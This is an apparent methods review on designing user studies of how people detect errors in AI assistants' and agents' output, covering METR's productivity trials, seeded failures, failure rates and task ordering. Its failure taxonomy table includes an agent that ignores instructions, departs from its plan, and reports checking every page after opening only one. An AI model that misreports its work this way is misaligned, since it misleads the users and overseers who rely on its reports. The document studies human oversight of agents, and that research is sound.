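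Personal tasks, such as planning a holiday, are harder to score because they have no single best answer, but parts of the result can still be right or wrong. In the $2,000 task, one participant noticed that the agent had recommended courses that did not exist. A team could decide in advance to check that every course exists, the prices are current and the total stays within budget. These checks work for any plan, but someone has to do them after each session. Alternatively, for a holiday task, researchers can prepare outputs for five or six destinations, with known errors in each, and let participants choose where they would like to go.

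### Set tasks or participants' own work

Researchers can also have participants bring tasks from their own work instead of assigning everyone the same one. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task. Their best estimate was that AI shortened the work by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Using the same task makes comparisons simpler because everyone faces the same difficulty, but Paradis and colleagues warn that an effect measured in the laboratory may not apply more broadly.

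In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real issues from their own work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that issue. Because the developers defined the issues before the coin flip, they couldn't choose easier work when AI was disallowed or split a task into smaller pieces when it was allowed.

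These tasks had real stakes and a natural stopping point. Developers worked until they were satisfied, then submitted the change to their project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They reported their time both before and after the review, so the total included addressing the reviewer's objections. AI made the work take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to measure time directly, or at least not to ask for overall impressions.

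The design has two drawbacks for a study of checking. The researchers don't know the right answer to each issue in advance, so they depend on reviewers to notice defects. The tasks also differ greatly, and one of Park's 19 participants fixed order bugs in a trading system while another added sound effects to a game. Park and colleagues accepted this variation for the sake of realism, because they wanted to describe how developers supervise agents. In a comparison of two assistants with so few people, differences between the tasks could easily be mistaken for differences between the assistants.

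### What METR changed, and why

Participants who bring their own tasks can also hold some back. A developer from the 2025 trial describes this in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer submitted neatly defined tasks to avoid the risk of having to do important or daunting ones without AI.

This had become a serious problem by the time of METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the method. The new experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it paid $50 an hour instead of $150. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others found it hard to report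 their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

The measured effects were therefore difficult to interpret. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks and people were those that AI seemed likely to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, which raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The adjustment deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

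METR listed several alternatives, including shorter experiments with higher pay, questionnaires, and a return to set tasks, and has since tried the last two. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

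The other attempt was the November pilot, which compared two models on one set task. METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold difficult ones. Nobody had to work without AI either, but this means the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

This problem may be smaller in a user study that compares two assistants, because every participant has help in both conditions. It could still arise if one assistant is clearly worse and people save their important work for the other. Researchers who use participants' own tasks should collect the full list of tasks before assigning conditions, and report how many tasks people dropped in each condition.

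In a study of checking, researchers can instead base set tasks on real work. A team studying data journalists might ask a newsroom for ten recent map requests and have the journalists who made the maps write down the right results and any unstated rules. The team would then pre-test the requests and give the suitable ones to journalists at other newspapers. The participants would recognise the work as their own kind of job, and the researchers would know the right answers before anyone started.

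## Seeding failures in the assistant's output

Even when the assistant usually fails a task, some participants may not see a failure, and those who do may see different ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tuna recipe task, for example, only five of the ten completed attempts ended in a wrong list.

Chance can also favour one condition. Suppose twelve people do one task with each of two interfaces, and a live agent fails half the time. Each interface would average six wrong outputs, but the two totals will differ by three or more in about 31% of such studies. Even if the totals match, one interface may get most of the obvious mistakes and the other most of the subtle ones.

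Researchers avoid this by seeding failures, which means deciding in advance which outputs are wrong and how. They can select real runs that went wrong, write errors by hand, instruct the model to make mistakes, or simulate the assistant.

### Silent defects and visible failures

A silent defect, unlike a visible failure, is found only when someone checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) saw many silent defects when eight people tried commercial agents. In one travel task, the agent's list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Someone who read only the list would have thought the date was right.

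The same failure can be silent in one interface and visible in another. For example, a wrong date would be visible if the booking tool compared the selected dates with the requested ones and displayed a warning. Researchers therefore need to classify every failure for each interface in the study.

Visible failures are useful for studying how people recover from a problem, but counting them in the detection rate would make participants look more careful than they were.

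Silent defects may also be the more serious kind in practice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users read descriptions of agent failures and rated them. The types they rated most severe tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show which failures people actually miss.

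### Selecting real runs that went wrong

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is an early model of this method. The researchers began with 660 questions about 70 datasets from the ARCADE benchmark. All the datasets had appeared online after February 2022, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers ran GPT-4 three times on each question and sampled 50 complex ones that it got wrong. They then gave these to Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data analysis tool at the time, which got 22 wrong. From these, they chose errors of several kinds on subjects that a general audience could follow.

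The assistant's output contained an error in eight of the study's ten main tasks. The assistant had misread the request, misunderstood the data or calculated something incorrectly. For example, when asked how many items bought in November were returned, it counted units instead of distinct products. When asked for the top five Nivea products, it overlooked a separate brand name in the data, "Nivea Men". In another task, it calculated percentages that added up to 100 across languages instead of across genres.

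Twenty-two analysts each worked through one to four tasks. Everyone assigned to a task saw the same code, explanation and data tables. Participants could not send the assistant further requests, because the researchers didn't want skill at writing prompts to affect the results. To make the setup plausible, the researchers told them that an intern had written the prompt and was unsure about the output.

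Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how analysts check, so they do not report a detection rate. However, they published a coded record of every session, which marks when an analyst noticed a possible problem. This happened in 28 of the 39 sessions with a faulty output and in 6 of the 13 with a correct output. These figures are not detection and false alarm rates, because an analyst could still accept or reject the output after looking into the possible problem.

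The records also show that some real errors are harder to notice than others. All four analysts who had the Nivea task noticed a problem, but only two of the five who had the inverted percentages did. One analyst missed the November error because the result matched what the assistant's explanation had led them to expect.

The main advantage of selection is realism, since both the error and the explanation around it come from a real assistant. But researchers have to screen many runs to find suitable errors, and more as assistants improve. If an assistant fails on 5% of its runs, they need about 440 runs to collect 22 wrong outputs, and many of those will be unsuitable. They also cannot choose which errors an output contains. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, the assistant applied its filters in the wrong order and also counted bookings as flights. One analyst noticed a problem in the explanation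 and later found another in the code. When an output contains two errors, it is unclear how to score someone who finds only one.

Later studies extended the method from single answers to an agent's long series of steps. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had 14 people review an agent's finished work with a tool that reopens the web pages the agent relied on. The tool keeps the agent's filters and searches in place, so participants could click around in the evidence as well as read it. To design the tool, the researchers analysed 96 recorded runs from a public collection of agent evaluations. Such collections could save other teams some of the screening, although the runs may come from outdated models.

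### Writing errors by hand or by instruction

Researchers can also seed errors by editing a correct output. This lets them control the type, position and number of errors, and they need only one good run. But an assistant's output has many connected parts. If the team changes a price in the final answer but not in the screenshot, the mismatch may give the error away. Editing also requires knowledge of the subject, because an error that looks subtle to a researcher may look absurd to an expert participant.

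Having the model produce the error is often quicker. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-4o Mini and a medical exam question. Under a hidden instruction to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation, the model attributed an abnormal heart sound to a narrowed valve. Without the instruction, it usually identified the correct cause, a hole in the heart.

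In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions on a much larger scale, with 1,372 participants across three experiments. The questions came from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, given in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant gave the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Compared with answering without the assistant, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

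Instructing the model to make a particular mistake works well for short questions with one tempting wrong answer. On a longer task, the model may ignore the instruction, make a different mistake or add a second one. Telling the model to be convincing may also make the error harder to find than an ordinary error. Researchers therefore have to read every output to see what participants received.

Another option is to use a model that is bad at the task. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash because it usually got their questions wrong. This produces natural errors, but they may not resemble those of the assistants people use at work.

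### Simulating the assistant

In a simulation, participants use what looks like a working assistant, but the researchers have scripted its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues built one because real agents vary widely in speed and quality. They used it to find out whether people should check an agent's work only at the end or also at a few earlier points. A mathematical model chose those points to minimise the total time.

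The simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each run was a stored sequence of 8, 12 or 16 steps with screenshots, and a loading screen imitated the wait for the agent. The researchers copied the errors from real failures. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, and in the game it went to the tomatoes instead of the onions. They placed each error at an early, middle or late step, but the shopping task was too short for a middle position. When participants found the first wrong step, they marked it and the agent redid the work from there.

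Forty-eight people did each kind of task once with the extra checks and once without. The error came at the same point both times, but the content was different, so people could not rely on remembering it. Everyone also had one run without an error.

The extra checks reduced the average time from about 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%. Because the researchers had set the position of each error, they could also measure how position affected the saving. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. The overall saving therefore depends on the mix of positions the researchers chose, and it might have disappeared if most errors had come late. With a live agent, the positions would have varied by chance, and this pattern would have been much harder to find.

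A simulation covers only what its designers expected. A participant could mark a wrong step but could not ask the agent why it had chosen an item. The method suits studies of when and where people check, but it is less suitable for studying how they question an assistant or explain a correction to it.

### Frozen outputs or a live assistant

A frozen output is saved in advance and shown unchanged to every participant. This makes comparisons simpler, because everyone who gets a task faces the same error. It also protects the study from model updates and lets other researchers repeat it with the same material.

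The main objection to seeding failures in prepared answers is that people don't normally use an assistant this way. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer is different from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. Someone who chose to ask may also trust the answer more than someone who is given it as an exercise.

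A live assistant avoids this problem, but participants may not see all of the seeded failures. Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to consult the assistant, and they did so on more than half of the questions. On the rest, they did not see the right or wrong answer that the researchers had arranged. A live assistant may also undo a seeded failure by correcting itself when a participant asks "Are you sure?"

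Frozen outputs are better for comparing two ways to present an agent's finished work, because the comparison concerns only what happens once the output exists. A study of when people turn to an assistant needs a live one. A reasonable compromise for studying correction is to freeze the first output and let participants continue with a live assistant. The team should then try some low-effort follow-ups, such as "Please check your work", on every seeded output. If a follow-up like this reliably removes the error, participants can succeed without finding it.

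### Reliance drills inside organisations

Hunter and colleagues propose that organisations seed failures in their employees' everyday work. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly impairs the AI system and sees whether the user rejects the faulty advice. These drills resemble phishing simulations, in which companies send their staff fake scam emails.

In one of Hunter and colleagues' hypothetical cases, doctors use an assistant to draft emails to patients. The investigator would put a medical mistake in a draft and see whether the doctor corrects it or tries to send the email. The investigator must be able to stop the drill before it harms anyone, which is harder when decisions are rushed or irreversible. Hunter and colleagues think drills for nuclear command and control would only ever be acceptable in a separate training environment.

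Their definition of over-reliance requires that a person follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Accepting a wrong output is not enough, because a quick answer with a small inaccuracy may still be more useful than a slow, perfect one. The seeded mistake therefore has to be bad enough to make the advice worse than the person's own work.

Drills could show how people check real work when they don't know they are being tested, conditions that are difficult to create in a laboratory. So far drills are only a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether they are worthwhile. Drills also require care over consent and debriefing.

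### What makes a good seeded failure

A good seeded failure is typical of current models, plausible on a first look, discoverable with the materials provided, consequential, and single.

The best source of typical failures is the pre-test, because it shows what the study's own assistant gets wrong. A taxonomy can help the team notice types of failure that it would otherwise overlook. Mittal and colleagues built one by sorting 6,623 descriptions of failures, found in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, into 23 types. The table applies five of these types to an invented task in which an agent looks for a cheap student apartment.

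| Type of failure | Share of the descriptions | Possible version in an apartment search | Silent or visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | The agent reloads the same page until time runs out | Visible |
| Ignoring an instruction | 13.0% | The agent leaves out the filter for student housing | Silent |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% | The agent agrees to sort by price but takes the first recommended apartment | Silent |
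| Misreporting its own actions | 10.3% | The agent reports that it checked every page of results but opened only one | Silent |
| Stopping too early | 4.5% | The agent hands back a list without comparing the prices | Visible |

These shares are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Among the 73 users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed, the proportion who had experienced a type of failure was unrelated to that type's share of the Reddit descriptions. The mix is also changing, with failures to follow instructions and plans falling from 31% of the descriptions to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. The taxonomy leaves out lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so researchers need to add ordinary mistakes like the miscalculations in Gu's study.

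A seeded error is usually plausible only when the rest of the agent's process is sensible. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. An agent that searches the right website and applies all but one of the filters correctly is more convincing than one that behaves strangely throughout.

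Whether participants can discover an error depends on what the researchers give them. In most of the wrong attempts at the tuna task, the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible. A record of the agent's actions does not directly show what it failed to look at. Participants can find such an omission only if they have access to the website or a saved copy.

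An error is consequential if it changes what the person would do with the output. A misspelled street name or a debatable choice may not change that. In Zhou and colleagues' trial of commercial agents, one agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, a choice some users could reasonably prefer. Choosing the wrong dates would have been a much better test.

Seeding a single error keeps scoring simple. The error may have several effects, as when one wrong filter changes a whole list.

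### A worked example: the wrong city

Zhang and colleagues introduce their tool with a request for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent has to search for Detroit, apply a student filter, sort by price and return the first result. In their illustration, it searches the wrong location. The following example, which uses made-up rents, shows how a team could build a similar failure.

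The team starts with a correct run that ends at an apartment for $650 a month. It repeats the run by hand, changing only the location, to Highland Park, a separate city almost entirely surrounded by Detroit. The cheapest student apartment there costs $695. The team saves the new results page and the page for that apartment, so that everything after the change is consistent with it. The final answer gives only a street address and the rent, without the city.

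| What the participant opens | What it shows | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A street address and a rent of $695 | No |
| List of steps | "Set location", "Apply student filter", "Sort by price" | No |
| Results page | "Highland Park, MI" in the location box, above a correctly filtered and sorted list | Yes |
| Page for the apartment | The full address, including the city | Yes |
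| Saved results for Detroit | A student apartment for $650 | Yes, and it supplies the right answer |

Participants have to open at least one of the last three pages and compare it with the request. Someone who checks only the student filter and the price order on the results page will find both correct and may miss the error.

The team should leave the agent's irrelevant steps in the record, because finding the right page is part of checking the answer. In the 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agents averaged about 12 steps and visited five pages. Only about three of the steps and two of the pages contained evidence for the answer.

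Some participants may not know that Highland Park is a separate city, or may consider it close enough to Detroit. The task sheet could say that the student needs an address within Detroit's city limits to qualify for a grant. A Highland Park address would then be unambiguously wrong, and relying on it would leave the student ineligible.

If the study compares two interfaces, the type of error can determine which one performs better. An interface that lists the agent's assumptions might display a wrong filter, such as "Location: Highland Park", at the top of the screen, where participants would catch it almost immediately. This is a real advantage, but a study that seeded only wrong filters would exaggerate it. The team should therefore include other types of error, such as an omission or a miscalculation, and choose them before seeing how each interface displays them.

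### Are hand-made errors realistic?

Hand-made errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and critics can object on either ground. They may be easier because researchers tend to write neat errors that are simple to score, and because edits may leave traces, such as a number in a different format. But a real assistant's output sometimes contains clues to its mistakes. Participants in the study by Gu and colleagues often noticed errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, for example, the assistant wrote that it was assuming the meaning of one column and that another was unclear, and five of the six analysts noticed a problem. A researcher who writes a smooth, confident explanation removes such clues and makes the error harder to find.

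Gu's study and Zhou's each used only one kind of error, so neither can settle the matter. Natural errors also vary so much in difficulty that no single level counts as realistic, but researchers can check whether the difficulty of their hand-made errors falls within the natural range.

Suppose a team has three hand-made errors and three real failures from the pre-test. It mixes them with correct outputs and shows them to six pilot participants, who won't take part in the main study. Two participants catch the first real failure, three catch the second and four catch the third. Among the hand-made errors, three participants catch the Highland Park error, which is within the range for real failures. All six catch a wrong deposit, and nobody catches an apartment that the agent left out.

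With six people, the pilot can identify only errors that nearly everyone or nearly nobody catches. If nobody catches an error, its true detection rate could still be as high as 39%. If everyone does, the rate could be as low as 61%. Both limits are at 95% confidence and use the same formula as the limits for repeated runs in a pre-test. Identifying these errors is still useful because they can't show much difference between two interfaces.

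The team asks participants how they noticed the wrong deposit and learns that the edited figure was in a slightly different font. It corrects the font and makes the error smaller. Hunter and colleagues suggest preparing mistakes of varying severity when investigators do not know where to set the threshold. Investigators can also vary how hard the mistakes are to notice. For the location error, Chicago would be easier to notice than Highland Park.

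For the missing apartment, the team tells participants that the output contains one error and asks them to find it. If most find it within a few minutes, the error is difficult but fair, and the team can keep it or add a small clue. If most still miss it, the materials don't contain enough information, and the team has to add some or drop the error. New pilot participants then try the revised versions.

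The team can also ask colleagues who use the assistant daily to guess which outputs are hand-made. If they guess much better than chance, the edits are probably noticeable to participants too.

One or two real failures are worth keeping in the main study. If an interface helps people catch the hand-made errors but not the real ones, its advantage may come from how the researchers wrote the hand-made ones.

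## How often the assistant should fail, and in what order

Seeding lets researchers decide how many of the outputs each participant sees are wrong, but every rate has a drawback. If half are wrong, each session has plenty of errors to catch, but participants may learn to distrust everything the assistant produces. People should behave more naturally if failures are as rare as in everyday use, but a small study will then have hardly any failures to analyse.

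### What each failure rate yields

The table assumes that each participant does eight tasks, four in each of two conditions. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a detection rate near 50%.

| Failure rate | Wrong outputs per condition, 12 participants | Margin | Wrong outputs per condition, 36 participants | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 | ±45 | about 14 | ±26 |
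| 25% | 12 | ±28 | 36 | ±16 |
| 50% | 24 | ±20 | 72 | ±12 |

The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because these figures treat every output as independent and one person's results tend to resemble each other. Even so, the table shows that a low failure rate requires many more participants. Thirty-six people at 10% produce barely more wrong outputs than twelve at 25%.

A failure rate of 50% is best when researchers care equally about the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because it gives both the same number of trials. A higher failure rate would measure detection more precisely but leave fewer correct outputs for measuring false alarms. At 100%, a participant who rejected everything without looking would get a perfect score.

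Some researchers make the assistant fail about 25% of the time. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts made 312 judgments of planted errors and 960 of correct ratings. They caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of those that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

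### Why people miss more of what is rare

A low failure rate also makes people more likely to miss the failures that remain. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is best known from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

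People could miss more targets because they get worse at telling them from other things, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one, which it calls a shift in criterion. For example, a reviewer might catch 77% of wrong outputs and reject 23% of correct ones. If the reviewer then becomes more reluctant to call anything wrong, those rates might fall to 60% and 11% with no change in sensitivity.

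The evidence points mainly to a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Most of the studies made targets very rare, typically 2% to 5% of trials, so they are weaker evidence about rates of 10% or 25%.

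A field experiment on human labelling comes closer to those rates. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied 290 people who competed for small prizes by identifying blasts, which are cancerous cells, in images of white blood cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. On the remaining third, people learned the right answer after responding. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some groups and 50% for others.

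When 20% of the images with feedback showed blasts, people missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback, and their false alarm rate was about 10% to 15%. When the share was 50%, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The images without feedback had the same share of blasts in every group, so what people had learned to expect was enough to change their answers. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of the images showed one.

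Searching an image for a cell is much simpler than checking a program or a travel plan. The participants in the field experiment also judged at least 200 images each, whereas someone who does eight tasks has little chance to learn a failure rate. That person's expectations will come mostly from everyday use of AI and from the practice tasks. Researchers should therefore plan the practice tasks as carefully as the main ones. If the assistant fails in half of the practice tasks and participants find out, they will probably be more suspicious when they start the main tasks.

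Checking less when errors are rare can also be perfectly sensible. If *r* is the failure rate, *d* the chance that a check finds an error, *L* the time lost to an error that slips through and *c* the time a check takes, then checking saves time on average when:

r × d × L > c

If an unnoticed error wastes an hour and a six-minute check catches four errors in five, checking is worth the time only when the assistant fails more than 12.5% of the time. At a 10% failure rate, each six-minute check saves an average of 4.8 minutes of wasted work. At 50%, it saves 24. Almost any check is therefore worthwhile in a study with a 50% failure rate, and participants will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would at work.

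Seeded failures can also affect which errors participants look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these rare Ts when the experiment also included 50 trials with feedback, in which a T was present either half the time or always. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the added trials. By analogy, if every seeded failure is a wrong search filter, participants may become good at spotting wrong filters and pay less attention to everything else, which is another reason to mix the types of error.

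### When frequent failures teach distrust

Participants often don't notice an assistant's failures, although the worry about high failure rates assumes that they do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for one of two answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much people still followed it.

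When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant less persuasive, presumably because the questions were too hard for participants to judge alone. In a trial run, students answered only 47% of these two-option questions correctly.

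Trust depends on the failure rate that participants perceive. If a study uses silent defects and shows no results until the end, it can probably set a high failure rate without damaging trust much. But some participants will find errors on their own, and each discovery acts as feedback. In a comparison of two interfaces, the one that reveals more errors will also make participants more suspicious, which may affect how they treat the other one afterwards.

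Even failures that everyone sees may reduce reliance only modestly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and everyone saw a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

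The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. These differences are probably real but small. Someone who expected the demonstrated success rate to continue would break even at 45 cents after one error and at 25 cents after five, so a fall of 20 cents would have been reasonable. Bids actually fell by six cents. Participants also had to write the request themselves, so their bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

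Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, too close to tell apart. A bid measures willingness to use a tool before seeing its output, not how carefully people check the output afterwards.

### A coding study with silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly observed people checking the work of a coding agent whose first code failed on two of every three tasks. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first code was correct once, had a silent defect once and failed visibly once.

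Participants' code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in. The check missed silent defects but caught visible failures, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed it because the total should have been zero.

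Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't.

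In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but often only by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to look over its own code. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

So these participants did not distrust everything, even though two in three outputs were wrong. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues. Nobody told the participants about the silent defects until the end of the first round, when they saw how their first three programs had done. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. Practice may explain part of this improvement. But one participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Showing participants their results halfway through a study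 can therefore change the behaviour the study is meant to measure.

### One correct output after a visible failure

In the study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. Seeing a failure seems to make people more careful, and a single success seems to be enough to make them less careful again.

This reading has some support, because Dissanayake and colleagues balanced the order of the three kinds of output across participants instead of letting them choose. But each person had the same order in both rounds, so the 24 cases come from twelve people and the 11 cases from only six. With so few people, a couple of weak programmers could make a large difference, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects in the study as a whole and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

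The two groups also met their silent defects in partly different tasks. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of cases in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The difference between the sequences remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average (p = 0.020). This adjustment helps, but each average comes from only 11 or 12 cases.

A harder problem is that fading alertness does not explain so low a figure. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had only worn off after a correct output, they should have fixed about the same share of the 11 defects, or four, but they fixed one. The 50% rate right after a visible failure is not far above 39%, so most of the contrast comes from an unusually poor result among six people. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because everyone had already seen a visible failure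 by the second round.

The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a rate of 40% for all silent defects that came after a visible failure, which means 14 of 35, but the two counts, 12 and 1, add up to 13. One reported significance test (p = 0.023) matches 13 of 24, not 12 of 24, so the first count is probably one too low, which hardly changes the comparison.

Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. It is a good reason to control what comes before each silent defect, even though it doesn't establish that vigilance lasts for one task. If visible failures preceded most of the silent defects in one condition and few in the other, the order alone might produce a difference that looks like an effect of the interface.

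### Late and serious errors

The position of a failure can also affect what participants say about the assistant afterwards. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had classified. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no error. The researchers had sorted the errors into serious and minor ones using other people's ratings.

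At the end, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. The average was 2.72 when a serious error came last and 3.35 when a minor error did. Clear differences between individual groups appeared only in the military setting, where a serious error at the end lowered trust compared with a minor one or none. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed smaller effects in the social media setting. When the researchers left out the control groups, the evidence that timing and severity interact weakened (p = 0.08).

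These trust ratings were given right after the last image, so they don't show whether anyone would have checked more carefully. They matter for any study that asks people to rate each interface right after using it, because an interface that more often ends on a serious error that participants notice may get a worse rating for that reason alone. Each condition should therefore end on a failure equally often, and the serious errors should be spread evenly too.

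### Choosing a sequence

When a study compares two interfaces, it is usually best to put the same number of failures in each condition and place them at random within limits. Equal numbers ensure that neither interface has more errors to catch by chance. Random placement makes it hard for participants to guess which output is wrong, and the limits prevent sequences such as four failures in a row.

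If every participant gets exactly one failure in each block of four tasks, anyone who suspects this can stop checking after finding it. The number can instead vary from person to person while the totals across participants stay equal. The table shows a plan for twelve people who do four tasks with interface A and four with interface B. All the seeded failures are silent defects.

| Participants | Wrong outputs with A | Wrong outputs with B |
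|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Task 2 | Tasks 3 and 4 |
| 3 and 4 | Task 3 | Tasks 2 and 4 |
| 5 and 6 | Task 4 | Tasks 2 and 3 |
| 7 and 8 | Tasks 3 and 4 | Task 2 |
| 9 and 10 | Tasks 2 and 4 | Task 3 |
| 11 and 12 | Tasks 2 and 3 | Task 4 |

The numbers refer to positions in the sequence. Each participant sees eight outputs, three of them wrong, for a failure rate of 37.5%. Across the twelve participants, each interface produces 18 wrong and 30 correct outputs, and its last output is wrong for six people. The first output from each interface is always correct, so everyone sees it work before it fails. The team assigns participants to the rows at random and separately varies which interface comes first and which task goes in each position.

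If the study also needs visible failures, they should come at the same positions in both conditions, with the same number of correct outputs before the next silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues used the same order in both rounds. Changing the order is safer, because a participant who learns that the second output was wrong may check that position more carefully next time.

Such a plan probably produces higher detection rates than daily use would. The ranking of the interfaces is more likely to carry over, but not certain to. Suppose interface A shows the agent's assumptions on the main screen, and B shows them only when the user opens a panel. At a 37.5% failure rate, people may open the panel often and do equally well with both. At 5%, they might stop opening it, and A would then be better. Researchers can look for signs of this by recording how often people open the panel after several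 correct outputs in a row.

To test whether people stop checking once they trust an assistant, a study can give them a run of correct outputs followed by a failure. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking at first, then leaving the work to the assistant once it seemed to be doing a good job. The design of Jones and colleagues, with four introductory conversations and one test, is a useful model. To show that the run made a difference, the study must also give some participants the same wrong output without the correct ones before it.

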